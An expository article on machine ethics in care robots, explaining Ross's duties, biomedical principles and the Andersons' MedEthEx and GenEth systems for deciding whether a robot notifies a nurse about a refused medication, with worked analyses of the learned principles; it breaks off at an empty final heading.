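# Moral principles, rules and learned norms in care robots and other autonomous systems

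## What does it mean for a robot to act on a moral reason?

Researchers in machine ethics, a field between computer science and philosophy, study how to build machines that take account of right and wrong when they act. Some of them give the machine an explicit moral component, software that works out which actions are morally permissible or which one is best. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues found 48 such machines in the literature, some of them robots and others only programs.

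A robot in a care home reminds a patient to take her medication, and she refuses. The component has to determine whether the robot should notify its overseer, meaning the nurse, doctor or other person it can alert, or respect her refusal and leave her alone.

The robot has a reason to report the missed dose, because it may harm her and a nurse who hears of it in time can act. It also has a reason not to, because she is an adult who has said no and a report would go over her head. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, imagine a robot that accepts a resident's first postponement because he is busy talking and little is at stake. Later a doctor indicates that he will soon be in much pain without the drug. Because of this new information, the robot goes to find a nurse when he ignores the second reminder.

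Machines similar to this one are already in people's homes. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) describes ElliQ, a companion robot for older people who live alone. It looks like a desk lamp, keeps track of a user's medications, and can notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell. In 2026, Washington State began paying for it through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme.

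Three research programmes have tackled the moral component in different ways. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, use machine learning to extract a principle from ethicists' verdicts on example dilemmas. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes their work with a third colleague to put this approach into a simulated and a real robot. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, designed an "ethical governor" that checks each proposed action against fixed rules before the robot carries it out. He built it for armed military robots, and it was later applied to patient care. Bertram Malle, a psychologist, and Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist, propose that a robot should learn the norms of the community it works in from the people who live by them.

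### Reasons, duties, rules and norms

The care robot is an autonomous system, meaning a machine that chooses its next action without a person approving each step. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) similarly defines machine autonomy as effective decision-making power over goals that influences some action in the real world. A robot that registers a "no" and then either drives to the nurses' station or stays away has made a choice, while a pillbox that beeps at eight o'clock has not.

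A moral reason is a fact about a situation that counts for or against an action. Suppose a patient has missed a dose of medication. The fact that she will be in pain without it is a moral reason for a care robot to notify the nurse, and the fact that she refused it is a moral reason not to. Some philosophers hold that a true moral agent needs consciousness and free will, and a care robot presumably has neither. A weaker definition is enough for engineering. Under this definition, a robot acts on a moral reason when the fact is an input to its choice, so that a different fact could have produced a different action.

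Suppose a patient twice refuses her painkiller and two robots each notify the nurse, one because a counter in its software has reached two refusals and the other because the missed dose will cause pain. An onlooker could not tell the robots apart. If the patient twice refused a vitamin tablet instead, only the first robot would notify the nurse. In the philosopher James Moor's terms, which Tolmeijer and colleagues adopt as a first sorting of ethical machines, the first robot is an implicit ethical agent, meaning that its designers took care over safety but put no ethics into the software. The second is an explicit ethical agent, which draws on ethical knowledge or reasoning when it decides.

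A robot may act on the reasons it has and still lack other relevant ones. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, call an action internally justified when the reasons the agent has favour it overall, and externally justified when the reasons that actually exist favour it overall. If a doctor cancelled a prescription an hour ago and nobody updated the robot, its report of a dangerous missed dose is internally but not externally justified.

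The vocabulary for describing conflicts between moral reasons comes from the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross, who used the term "prima facie duty" for a duty that binds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, gives the case of someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. Breaking it is right, but the duty to keep promises still exists, even though a stronger duty overrides it. In the care home, the duty to prevent harm and the duty to respect the patient's choice both hold, and one will have to override the other.

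Ross's provisional list has seven duties: fidelity (keeping promises), reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence (doing good to others), self-improvement, and non-maleficence (not injuring others). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts only five as basic, leaving out justice and self-improvement. It also gives a reading, which it marks as controversial, that a prima facie duty simply is a moral reason for or against an act. That reading suits a robot well, since software can store "this would harm her" as a fact with a weight.

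Respect for a patient's own choice appears on neither list. It is one of the four principles of biomedical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979. Respect for autonomy requires health workers not to interfere with a patient's effective control over her own care. Beneficence requires them to promote her welfare, and nonmaleficence requires them not to harm her. Justice concerns the fair distribution of health services and burdens. The first three apply directly to the refused tablet. Justice would also apply if, say, the only nurse on the shift had to leave another patient to answer the robot's call.

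A refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient intends it, understands her situation and what will follow, and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain, the effects of other drugs or irrational fear. So the robot also has to work out how much weight to give her refusal, which may be harder than comparing it with other considerations.

Ross thought that no formula could weigh these duties against one another. He allowed that non-maleficence is in general more binding than beneficence, but he wrote that when we judge a particular act, "there is no principle by which we can draw the conclusion". He compared this to judging the beauty of a poem, which nobody deduces from the beauty of its parts. Anderson and Anderson accept his duties but hold that where ethicists agree about particular cases, a method can derive a general principle from their agreement.

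A principle, in this usage, is a general statement of which duties prevail when they conflict. A crude example is "Notify the nurse if the missed dose would cause harm; otherwise accept the refusal." Beauchamp and Childress's four "principles" are prima facie duties in this vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* distinguishes contributory principles, which establish only that some feature counts for or against an act, from absolute ones, which make every act of a given kind wrong overall. Ross's duties are contributory. The Andersons' principle also compares duties, so it isn't absolute in that sense, but it has to produce a verdict because the robot has to act.

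A rule is an if-then statement that forbids, requires or triggers an action when its conditions hold, such as "If a patient refuses a heart drug, notify the nurse within ten minutes." A robot following the rule has nothing to weigh at the bedside. The rule includes a moral reason if the designer wrote the harm into the condition, but not if the condition is only a number of refusals and the designer left the reason unstated. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that each exception to a strict rule requires an amendment, until the rule becomes extremely long.

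A norm is an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, which a community largely follows and demands of its members. On one ward, for example, aides may report every missed dose and criticise a colleague who doesn't. ElliQ's designers gave the robot something close to a norm when, according to Berlinger and colleagues, they built it not to discuss medication while the user has a guest. Nallur uses the word more loosely, for any constraint on behaviour that structures the social order among several agents. On the narrower definition, a programmer can't create a norm just by coding it into a robot, because the people on the ward have to follow it and expect it of each other.

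### Ranking, filtering and setting goals

The same principle will do different work depending on where it sits in the robot's control software.

A moral principle can rank all the actions open to a robot. Anderson and Anderson imagine a robot that ranks notifying the nurse, reminding the patient again, continuing its rounds and charging its battery by ethical preference, then chooses the top one. It carries out that choice through steps with no moral significance of their own, such as driving down a corridor. The Andersons see an advantage in ranking actions over only checking whether each is acceptable, because moral considerations can then lead a robot to help someone as well as stop it from doing harm.

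The moral component can also act as a filter, allowing or blocking actions chosen by the ordinary task software. The governor works this way. Engineers can in principle add such a filter to a robot without rebuilding the rest, which makes the design attractive. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz examines the problems that follow and a series of repairs to the design.

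Suppose the robot proposes to move on to the next patient and the filter blocks that. The robot might then do nothing, which may also be wrong. So the designers add inaction to the list of forbidden options and have the robot pick the best permitted action. But sometimes every option is forbidden. Scheutz's example is a robot that looks after a largely immobile person at home. The patient wakes in excruciating pain and asks for medication. The robot is obliged to consult a remote supervisor before giving any, but the connection is down. It can either break that obligation by giving the drug, which would be harmless, or let the patient suffer needlessly.

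If a filter blocks a robot's chosen action, the designers could have it fall back on the action with the highest utility, the robot's internal score for how good an outcome is. That score may include energy use and leave out harm altogether. If they add moral costs to it, they have to fix a rate for trading those costs against the others. Scheutz argues that energy cost ought never to decide whether a robot carries a badly wounded person straight to hospital or calls for help and waits, so moral and non-moral costs may need combining differently in different situations. He concludes that small fixes will not do and that a robot needs explicit representations of obligations, norms and values to reason with. He argues from constructed cases, and he grants that nobody yet has a clear account of what human moral competence consists of. Still, any filter that only blocks actions faces the problem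 that a blocked robot just stands there. Baum and colleagues' "moral shield" acts earlier, removing impermissible actions before the robot's learned behaviour chooses among the rest.

The remaining place for a moral reason is before the action, where the robot gets its goals. Nallur describes an experiment in which Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield added a "consequence engine" to a small humanoid robot. Every few seconds the engine simulated the results of the robot's current plan and scored them against Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, with the largest penalty for harm to a human. When it predicted a violation, it interrupted the plan and issued a new goal, and the robot returned to its old goal afterwards. A care robot with this design might be carrying a jug of water when the refused dose becomes dangerous, and the engine would replace "deliver the water" with "find the nurse".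 Each interruption gives the robot something else to do, so Nallur's summary of the engine as ruling things out is incomplete. He warns that the design is fragile, because a single typing error in the scoring code could reverse the robot's priorities.

### Morality in advance, or from cases

Wherever the component sits, designers can specify its content in advance, which the literature calls a top-down approach. For example, a hospital writes down which refusals a robot must report, and programmers translate the document into code. The robot's behaviour is then predictable, but Tolmeijer and colleagues note that people rarely state moral knowledge in the detail a machine needs, so the translation can lose or distort it. Nallur adds that somebody must decide beforehand which rules to include, and a robot that runs on those rules alone will struggle in situations they do not cover.

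The alternative, bottom-up approach is to let the system learn from cases labelled with the right answers, or from feedback as it works. Nurses might judge fifty past refusals, and a learning program would look for what separates the ones they would report from the rest. Nobody has to state the rule, but the program may find the wrong one. If every serious refusal among the fifty happened in the evening, it may base its decisions on the time of day instead of the harm.

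Hybrid approaches combine the two. Anderson and Anderson specify in advance only that actions have ethically relevant features, such as harm or benefit, which the system records, and that it has a duty to minimise or maximise each one. The system learns the particular features and the balance between the duties from cases. In Baum and colleagues' approach, a "moral judge", who can be a human, corrects the robot by telling it what it should have done and why: "You should have told me, because she is diabetic." *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) likewise describes a robot that infers its obligations from reasons it has learned.

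### Four kinds of new case

No list of rules or set of training cases will cover everything a care robot meets. Scheutz attributes this to the world being "open", with new things and events that designers could not anticipate. In one of his examples, a cat jumps on a stationary robot vacuum cleaner, the machine starts up, and the frightened cat leaps off and sprains its ankle. The robot has no record that it did any harm, so it can't learn from the accident either.

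The ability at stake is generalisation, which means reaching the right verdict for the right reason in a case that the system's designers and training did not cover. The reason matters because a robot that counts refusals will sometimes be right by luck. It helps to distinguish four kinds of new case, because a design may handle one kind and fail on another.

- A new combination of known features. The robot's training cases include clear-headed patients who refused something trivial and confused patients who refused something vital. Now a clear-headed patient, who understands the consequences, refuses the drug that keeps her alive.
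- A feature the system has never recorded. The robot records harm, benefit and respect for autonomy. A patient refuses her tablets and adds that her son, who is the overseer on file, does not know she is ill and must not find out. Nothing in the robot's data stands for a confidence.
- A known feature that now counts the other way. A refusal normally counts against notifying anyone. This patient has a recurring psychosis, and while she was well she signed a request that staff treat any refusal of this drug as a sign of relapse and call the nurse at once. Moral particularists, who doubt that general principles fit every situation, expect this sort of thing often: on their view, as Tolmeijer and colleagues explain it, the role a feature plays depends on the other features around it.
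- A different setting or job. The robot moves from the care home to a ward that runs a drug trial. The tablets are experimental, the participants may withdraw whenever they like without giving a reason, and the researchers need to know about every missed dose.

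## How do the Andersons derive a moral principle from ethicists' verdicts?

Ross left the weighing of duties to judgment. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, object that this lets people do whatever they feel like, because anyone can claim that the duty on their own side is the weightiest. Their earlier program, Jeremy, instead calculated the right action using hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure for everyone it affects. The user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each person would get and how likely that was, and the program multiplied each amount by its likelihood and added the results. A machine can do this calculation at least as well as a person can, but most ethicists reject the theory because it can favour killing one person to save five.

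The Andersons start with cases on which ethicists agree. A learning program looks for a general statement that fits the verdicts, and the researchers then test that statement on further cases and revise it where it conflicts with the ethicists' view. They took this method of moving back and forth between cases and principles from the philosopher John Rawls, who called it reflective equilibrium. They acknowledge that the program can learn only where the experts agree.

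### MedEthEx: three duties fixed in advance

The first program built this way, MedEthEx, advises on a single dilemma. When a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker recommended, the worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal as final.

The designers built MedEthEx around non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy, three of Beauchamp and Childress's four duties. For each action, an ethicist enters a number for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. A non-maleficence score of -2 means that the action will probably cause severe harm that could have been avoided, and +2 means that it will probably prevent severe harm. Beneficence scores use the same range for losses and gains in the patient's quality of life. Trying again to persuade the patient scores -1 on autonomy. Accepting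 the refusal scores +1 if the worker doubts that the decision is fully autonomous and +2 if she believes it is. Neither option scores -2 on autonomy, because neither forces the treatment on the patient.

MedEthEx learned from four cases, with verdicts from the project's own ethicist and from published discussions by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. Each group of three numbers in the table gives the values for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order. The last column shows the better action's scores minus the worse action's.

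| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic for a probably fatal infection, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, -1 | -2, -2, +2 | Accept | -4, -4, +3 |
| A drug that would ease some symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, +1, -1 | 0, -1, +1 | Accept | 0, -2, +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | +1, +1, -1 | -1, -1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, -2 |
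| Safe surgery to remove a large facial growth, because depression has resigned him to being an outcast | 0, +2, -1 | 0, -2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, -2 |

The entries in the last column are duty differentials. A duty differential, written Δ, is how much better one action satisfies a duty than another action does. From these four cases and their reversals, MedEthEx learned that one action is preferable to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

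- Δautonomy ≥ 3
- Δnon-maleficence ≥ -1 and Δbeneficence ≥ -3 and Δautonomy ≥ -1
- Δnon-maleficence ≥ 1 and Δautonomy ≥ -2
- Δbeneficence ≥ 3 and Δautonomy ≥ -2

Δautonomy reaches 3 only when the worker accepts a fully autonomous refusal, so the worker should accept such a refusal however much harm will follow. If the refusal is less than fully autonomous, the worker should challenge it when accepting it would lead to any harm or to the loss of a large benefit, and otherwise accept it. Anderson and colleagues point out that this fits Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to help.

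A weighted sum of the duties cannot reproduce the verdicts in all four training cases. Call the weights n, b and a, for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The virus case requires a > b and the facial surgery case requires 2b > a, so a and b are both positive. The chemotherapy case requires n + b > a, and the antibiotic case requires 3a > 4(n + b). Together these two imply 3a > 4a, which is impossible for positive a. A fully autonomous refusal not only weighs more than a doubtful one but also changes how the other duties count, and a list of alternative conditions can represent that.

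The principle gave the right answer in the other 14 of the dilemma's 18 cases. The cases combine three levels of harm at stake, three levels of benefit, and a refusal that is or isn't fully autonomous. Four examples were enough to produce all 18 verdicts, but this is a modest test of generalisation. The antibiotic case alone settles the nine cases with a fully autonomous refusal, and the 14 new cases differ from the training examples only in the same three numbers. Someone still had to listen to the patient and decide that his belief about cancer was self-deception and not, say, distrust of a particular doctor.

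The verdicts also do not determine the principle by themselves. Anderson and colleagues note that other sets of conditions would fit the same four cases. Their learning algorithm is biased towards restricting as few duties as possible, and it treats an untested region as free of counterexamples until somebody supplies one.

### GenEth: finding the duties as well

In *GENETH* (2013), Anderson and Anderson dropped the assumption that somebody already knows which duties matter and how finely to grade them. Their program, GenEth, is a general tool for building principles in dialogue with an ethicist. It starts with no features, duties or scales, only the assumption that each feature brings a duty to minimise or maximise it.

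An action then becomes a list of whole numbers, one per duty. Suppose notifying the nurse satisfies the duty to minimise harm and violates the duty to respect autonomy (+1, -1), while leaving the patient alone does the reverse (-1, +1). Subtracting the second list from the first gives a differential of +2 on harm and -2 on autonomy. For this conflict, GenEth stores only that differential and which action was right.

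A principle is a test called p(a1, a2), which should come out true when action a1 is ethically preferable to action a2. It consists of one or more clauses. Each clause sets a lower bound for the differential of each duty, and a clause holds only if every differential reaches its bound. The whole test comes out true if any clause holds. In general form:

p(a1, a2) is true if (Δd1 ≥ v11 and Δd2 ≥ v12 and ...) or (Δd1 ≥ v21 and Δd2 ≥ v22 and ...) or ...

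Here d1, d2 and so on are the duties, and each v is a whole number that the program must find. A bound equal to the differential's lowest possible value excludes nothing, so the printed principle omits it.

GenEth searches for the bounds using inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that looks for logical statements that fit positive and negative examples. A positive case lists the better action first. GenEth makes a negative case from it by swapping the two actions, which reverses every sign. The program then does the following:

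1. It sets every bound to its lowest possible value, so that p is true of every pair of actions. At this stage the principle treats all actions as equally preferable.
2. It raises bounds, one unit at a time, until no negative case satisfies the clause.
3. If this also shuts out a positive case, it adds a new clause, again with all bounds at their lowest, and raises those until the clause covers at least one of the leftover positive cases and no negative one.
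4. It repeats this until the principle covers every positive case and no negative case.

With a single duty, scored from -1 to +1, the difference between two actions' scores (Δ) runs from -2 to +2. If an ethicist supplies one case in which the right action satisfies the duty (+1) and the wrong one violates it (-1), the positive case has Δ = 2 and the negative case has Δ = -2. The starting principle, Δ ≥ -2, covers both. Raising the lower bound by one gives Δ ≥ -1, which excludes the negative case, so the search stops. A principle of Δ = 2 would also fit the evidence, but it would not settle any pair of actions with a smaller difference.

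If learning stops early, at Δ ≥ -1, two actions that satisfy the duty equally (Δ = 0) are each preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson use this example to show why a verdict on an untested case is provisional. They fix the problem by adding the equal pairs as negative cases, which raises the bound to Δ ≥ 1.

A driving example in *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) shows how the program adds a clause. The question is whether a car should take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the other lane is clear. The car should leave him alone, and the only differential is +2 on respect for his autonomy, so the program learns Δautonomy ≥ -1. In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of his lane with nothing ahead. The car should take over, with differentials of +2 on staying in lane and -2 on autonomy. No tightening of the existing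 clause covers both cases and excludes both reversals, so the program ends up with two clauses: (Δlane ≥ -1 and Δautonomy ≥ -1) or Δlane ≥ 1.

The same paper gives reasons for preferring this kind of learning to statistical methods. Cases on which ethicists agree are scarce, and a support vector machine, a common statistical classifier, would offer almost no explanation of its output. With GenEth, anyone can trace a robot's choice to the clause that justified it, and from there to the cases that produced the clause. The principle does not represent probability, though, and the paper leaves uncertainty about an action's consequences to whatever component supplies the duty values.

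### The refused medication, case by case

The Andersons' main demonstration is a care robot's dilemma over whether to notify an overseer about a missed medicine. The user starts by giving GenEth only the two possible actions, notifying and not notifying.

In the opening case, a doctor has prescribed a drug that the patient must take at a particular time or suffer harm, and the patient refuses it. The right action is to notify. Asked what feature makes the difference, the user enters harm, which is present if the robot does not notify. GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm, scored from -1 to +1, and gives notifying +1 and not notifying -1. The search runs exactly as in the one-duty example and stops at the same point:

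- Δharm ≥ -1

GenEth next asks for a case with the opposite verdict, because it has none yet. The user describes a patient who doesn't want a drug that would make them slightly more comfortable. In this case the robot should not notify. The relevant feature seems to be benefit, but the right action lacks it, so GenEth proposes a duty to minimise benefit. The user rejects this, and GenEth switches to a duty to maximise benefit. The right action is now worse on the only duty in the case. A wider scale for benefit wouldn't help, so GenEth prompts for another feature, one that favours not notifying. The user enters respect for the patient's autonomy.

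The user also has to go back to the opening case, since that patient refused too, and add the same autonomy scores to it. After that the differentials in favour of the right action are +2 on harm and -2 on autonomy in the opening case, and -2 on benefit and +2 on autonomy in the comfort case. The new principle is:

- Δharm ≥ 1, or
- Δharm ≥ -1 and Δautonomy ≥ -1

The principle no longer includes benefit, the feature that started the discussion, because harm and autonomy are enough to tell the two cases apart. So GenEth seeks a case in which benefit favours the right action. The user supplies one in which a patient refuses a drug that would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the right action is to notify.

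On the existing scales this patient is identical to the one who declined a little comfort: notifying scores +1 on benefit and -1 on autonomy in both. Yet the verdicts are opposite. GenEth detects the contradiction and asks the user either to change a verdict or to find a difference between the cases. The difference is one of degree. The user widens the benefit scale to run from -2 to +2 and scores the new case at the extremes, which gives a differential of +4. The principle becomes:

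- Δharm ≥ 1, or
- Δbenefit ≥ 3, or
- Δharm ≥ -1 and Δbenefit ≥ -3 and Δautonomy ≥ -1

Anderson and Anderson wanted to see whether GenEth could rediscover the MedEthEx principle without being given its duties and scales. They judge that GenEth now gives answers equivalent to those of MedEthEx for this dilemma.

They then add a patient whom the earlier work had not considered. The drug again offers only a small benefit, but this patient doesn't refuse. He doesn't respond at all, and the robot should notify, because somebody needs to know that he isn't answering. When the user enters scores for benefit and autonomy, they match the comfort case, and the program reports another contradiction. No finer grading of benefit will resolve it. What is missing this time is a feature, interaction, and GenEth infers a duty to maximise it. Notifying scores (0, +1, -1, +1) on harm, benefit, autonomy and interaction,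 and not notifying scores (0, -1, +1, -1). The final principle is:

- Δharm ≥ 1, or
- Δinteraction ≥ 1, or
- Δbenefit ≥ 3, or
- Δharm ≥ -1 and Δbenefit ≥ -3 and Δautonomy ≥ -1 and Δinteraction ≥ -1

Each time the program represented two cases the same way but the ethicist judged them differently, the ethicist had to resolve the contradiction by stating the difference, which added a distinction to the program's vocabulary. This is a sensible way to discover which features matter, but it depends on someone thinking of the awkward cases. GenEth can prompt for a case with an opposite verdict or an unused duty, but it cannot suggest a situation such as a patient falling silent.

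### Testing the final principle

The calculations that follow use only the Andersons' published principle and its scales, but the Andersons did not do them. A reader can repeat each one by hand.

Within the dilemma it was built for, the principle always favors exactly one action. Harm is either at stake or not, the benefit is absent, small or large, and the patient has either answered or stayed silent, which makes twelve possible situations. Respect for autonomy counts against notifying in all of them. In each, p is true in one direction and false in the other. The robot should leave the patient alone in only two situations, where he has answered, no harm is at stake and he stands to lose a small benefit or none. In the other ten, it should notify.

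Any recorded harm therefore outranks any refusal. The harm scale has no degrees, because no case in the dialogue required them, so a mild headache and a fatal heart attack receive the same score. The autonomy scale lacks a degree that MedEthEx's had. GenEth's principle includes three of MedEthEx's four conditions. The missing condition, Δautonomy ≥ 3, protected the man who refused an antibiotic on religious grounds, so this robot would report him if he refused it in the robot's presence.

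Anderson and Anderson explain in a footnote that the new dilemma doesn't need such a wide range for autonomy. This is partly right, because calling a nurse is a milder step than pressing a patient to change his mind, and the nurse can still respect his decision. But a patient may also object to the call itself, and the principle doesn't account for how carefully he has considered that objection. This would be easy to fix. If an ethicist entered the verdict "do not notify" for the antibiotic case, it would contradict the opening case, and GenEth would prompt the ethicist for a new feature or a wider scale.

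Problems arise when the duties that favoured notifying conflict. Suppose the robot is with a patient who has stopped responding when it learns that another patient has missed a heart drug. It can leave to report the missed dose, or stay and keep trying to get a response. In this example, leaving scores +1 on harm and -1 on interaction, staying scores the reverse, and both score 0 on the other duties.

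- Leaving compared with staying: Δharm = 2, so the harm clause holds and leaving is preferable.
- Staying compared with leaving: Δinteraction = 2, so the interaction clause holds and staying is preferable.

So p is true in both directions. The same thing happens between preventing harm and securing a large benefit, and in any principle of this form that has two clauses of one duty each, whenever those duties conflict. For example, after six training cases the 2014 driving principle includes the clauses Δlane ≥ 1 and Δcollision ≥ 1, so swerving out of the lane to avoid a crash is preferable to staying in the lane and crashing, and the reverse is also true.

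*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a GenEth principle as using inequalities to divide the space of feature differences into regions. For a strict preference, the region where the first action is preferred should not overlap with its mirror image, where the second is preferred. The principle's two regions overlap widely, and no training cases fell in the overlap.

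One could read p more weakly, as "at least as good as", and treat two actions as tied when p holds in both directions. The Andersons allow for ties, since they describe groups of actions with equal preference, from which the robot may pick any. But some of the ties on this reading are odd, because an action that prevents harm can tie with one that doesn't. If the first scores +1 on harm and the second scores 0, with everything else equal, the harm clause makes the first at least as good as the second. The four-part clause also makes the second at least as good as the first, because a differential of -1 is within its bounds.

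The weaker reading also needs the relation to be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Without this, sorting a list of actions need not put the best one at the top. Take three actions, scored on harm and interaction, with the other duties at 0:

- A = (-1, 0)
- B = (+1, -1)
- C = (+1, 0)

p(A, B) holds, because Δinteraction is 1. p(B, C) holds through the four-part clause, because Δharm is 0 and Δinteraction is -1, which that clause permits. But p(A, C) fails. Δharm is -2, which rules out both the harm clause and the four-part clause, and there is no difference in interaction or benefit for the remaining clauses to pick up. So transitivity breaks. Harm alone is enough to break it: three actions scoring -1, 0 and +1 on harm and equal on everything else give the same pattern, because each step down is small enough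 to pass and the two steps together are not.

This could affect what a robot does. A simple sorting routine might compare neighbours in a list and swap them only when p is false. If the list starts in the order A, B, C, both neighbouring pairs pass, so the routine stops and the robot performs A, even though C is better than A on harm and no worse on anything. If the list had started in the order C, B, A, the robot would have performed C.

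In 2006 the researchers listed "Are they transitive?" among the unknowns about how duties relate, and gave these unknowns as a reason for choosing such a flexible learning method. The 2013 GenEth paper states, without showing a proof, that the relation is transitive and can therefore sort a list of actions. Transitivity doesn't matter in the two-action dilemma, because sorting two actions doesn't require it. The scores in that dilemma also mirror each other, so every differential is an even number and the odd ties never arise. Anderson and Anderson name dilemmas with more than two actions, which lack that symmetry, as a task for future research.

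Later accounts keep the form of the principle. The 2014 GenEth paper again uses the word "transitive". *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) uses it too, and describes the result as a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked but must still be transitive. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) adds a way to justify a robot's choices as a set of arguments that attack and defend one another. The principle is still a list of lower bounds, and the robot still uses it to sort its actions. That robot has six actions and a principle with seven duties, so the exact numbers in these counterexamples don't carry over to it, but its principle has the same kind of clause that produces them.

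More verdicts would help. If ethicists agreed that the robot should leave the silent patient and report the heart drug, GenEth would have a negative case that satisfies the interaction clause. GenEth could exclude that case by requiring Δharm ≥ -1 in that clause too. Staying would then no longer be preferable to leaving, and p(A, B) above would fail, as it should. To fix the odd ties, the equal pairs would have to be entered as negative cases, as the Andersons did in the one-duty example. Someone would have to do this for every pair of duties that can conflict, and the number of pairs rises from six with four duties to twenty-one with seven.

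It would be easier to change the selection step. Instead of sorting the actions, the robot could discard every action that loses to another without also beating it, and choose from the rest. Under the medication principle, such one-way wins can never form a circle, so at least one action always survives. A one-way win never involves a loss on harm or interaction. In a circle, gains and losses on each duty have to cancel, so harm and interaction would have to stay level throughout. Each step would then have to gain at least 4 on benefit while losing at most 2 on autonomy, or gain 2 on autonomy while losing at most 2 on benefit, and no mixture of those steps adds up to zero. In the example with A, B and C, this procedure discards A. It leaves the silent patient and the missed heart drug tied until the ethicists give a verdict.

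## How does that principle run an eldercare robot, and how was it tested?

The medication principle settles a single choice between two actions, but a robot on its rounds has more options, and its circumstances change while it works. Anderson and Anderson therefore propose what they call a case-supported principle-based behaviour paradigm, in which the robot ranks all its ethically significant actions again each time it chooses what to do next.

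Liao and colleagues describe a full version for a robot that looks after an elderly person. The robot has six actions. It can charge its battery, remind the patient to take a medicine, engage her if she has not moved for some time, warn her that it will contact the overseer, notify the overseer, or "seek task", which means returning to a waiting position when there is nothing to do.

### From perceptions to a choice

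In each cycle the robot goes through the same steps:

1. It reduces what it knows to ten yes-or-no perceptions. They cover whether the battery is low or full, whether a medicine is due, whether the robot has reminded the patient and she has refused, whether she has stayed still too long, whether the robot has tried to engage her and got no response, and whether it has warned her and she has ignored the warning.
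2. A decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, turns the perceptions into a score for every action on each of seven duties.
3. The principle compares the actions in pairs, and a sorting routine puts them in order.
4. The robot carries out the action at the top.

The duties are to honour commitments (such as a doctor's orders), stay ready for work (which depends mostly on battery charge), minimise harm, maximise good, minimise non-interaction, respect autonomy and prevent persistent immobility. Scores run from -2, a serious violation, to +2. The project's ethicist developed the duties with GenEth and also supplied the scored examples from which a program built the decision tree. The ethicist's judgement therefore shapes both the scores and the principle, which has ten clauses with a lower bound for each duty.

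### One refused dose

When a medicine falls due, reminding is the only action that keeps a commitment. A table in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, scores reminding +1 on keeping commitments and the other five actions -1. One clause of the principle prefers an action that is at least one step better on commitments and no worse on harm, as long as it doesn't lose too much on readiness and good, so reminding ranks first.

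Suppose the patient then refuses. Four of the ten perceptions are now true: the battery is full, a medicine is due, the robot has reminded her, and she has refused. Liao and colleagues give every action a score of 0 on non-interaction and immobility. Their scores on the other five duties are:

| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 0 | -1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
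| Readiness | +1 | -1 | -1 | 0 | 0 | -1 |
| Harm | -1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | -1 |
| Good | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | +1 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1 | -2 | 0 |

Warning is one step better than notifying on autonomy, and the two are equal on every other duty. Under one clause, an action is acceptable if it is no worse than the alternative on every duty, except that it may be one step worse on readiness, so warning ranks above notifying.

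Compared with seeking a task, warning is two steps better on harm and one better on readiness, but two worse on good and one worse on autonomy. Another clause covers this case:

- Δharm ≥ 1 and Δcommitments ≥ -1 and Δgood ≥ -2 and Δimmobility ≥ 0

The clause sets no limit on losses of readiness, interaction or autonomy, and it also puts warning ahead of charging, engaging and reminding. The final order is warn, notify, seek task, charge, engage, remind, so the robot warns her. The principle ranks one action above the other in each of the fifteen pairs, and the ties and cycles that this form of principle allows do not arise here.

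If she ignores the warning, that perception becomes true and the tree produces a new table, but the principle stays the same. Notifying will now rank first if, for example, its score on harm rises one step above warning's, because the clause on harm applies no matter how much autonomy the patient loses.

Liao and colleagues also consider a robot whose sensors report a low battery and a full one at the same time. They add a perception for a faulty battery and a few rules that settle the conflict in favour of "low". Charging then scores +2 on readiness, but warning still ranks first. They overlook a resulting tie lower in the ranking, where one clause puts charging ahead of seeking a task and another does the reverse. The tie makes no difference while the patient is refusing her medicine, but it could matter when nothing more urgent needs doing.

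A larger problem is that none of the ten perceptions records what the medicine is for. The same perceptions always produce the same scores, so the published robot treats a refused vitamin tablet like a refused heart drug. The medication principle depended on that distinction, which GenEth needed several rounds of dialogue to draw. For the robot to use it, the designers would have to add perceptions of how much is at stake with each drug and score new examples for the tree.

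### Explaining the choice

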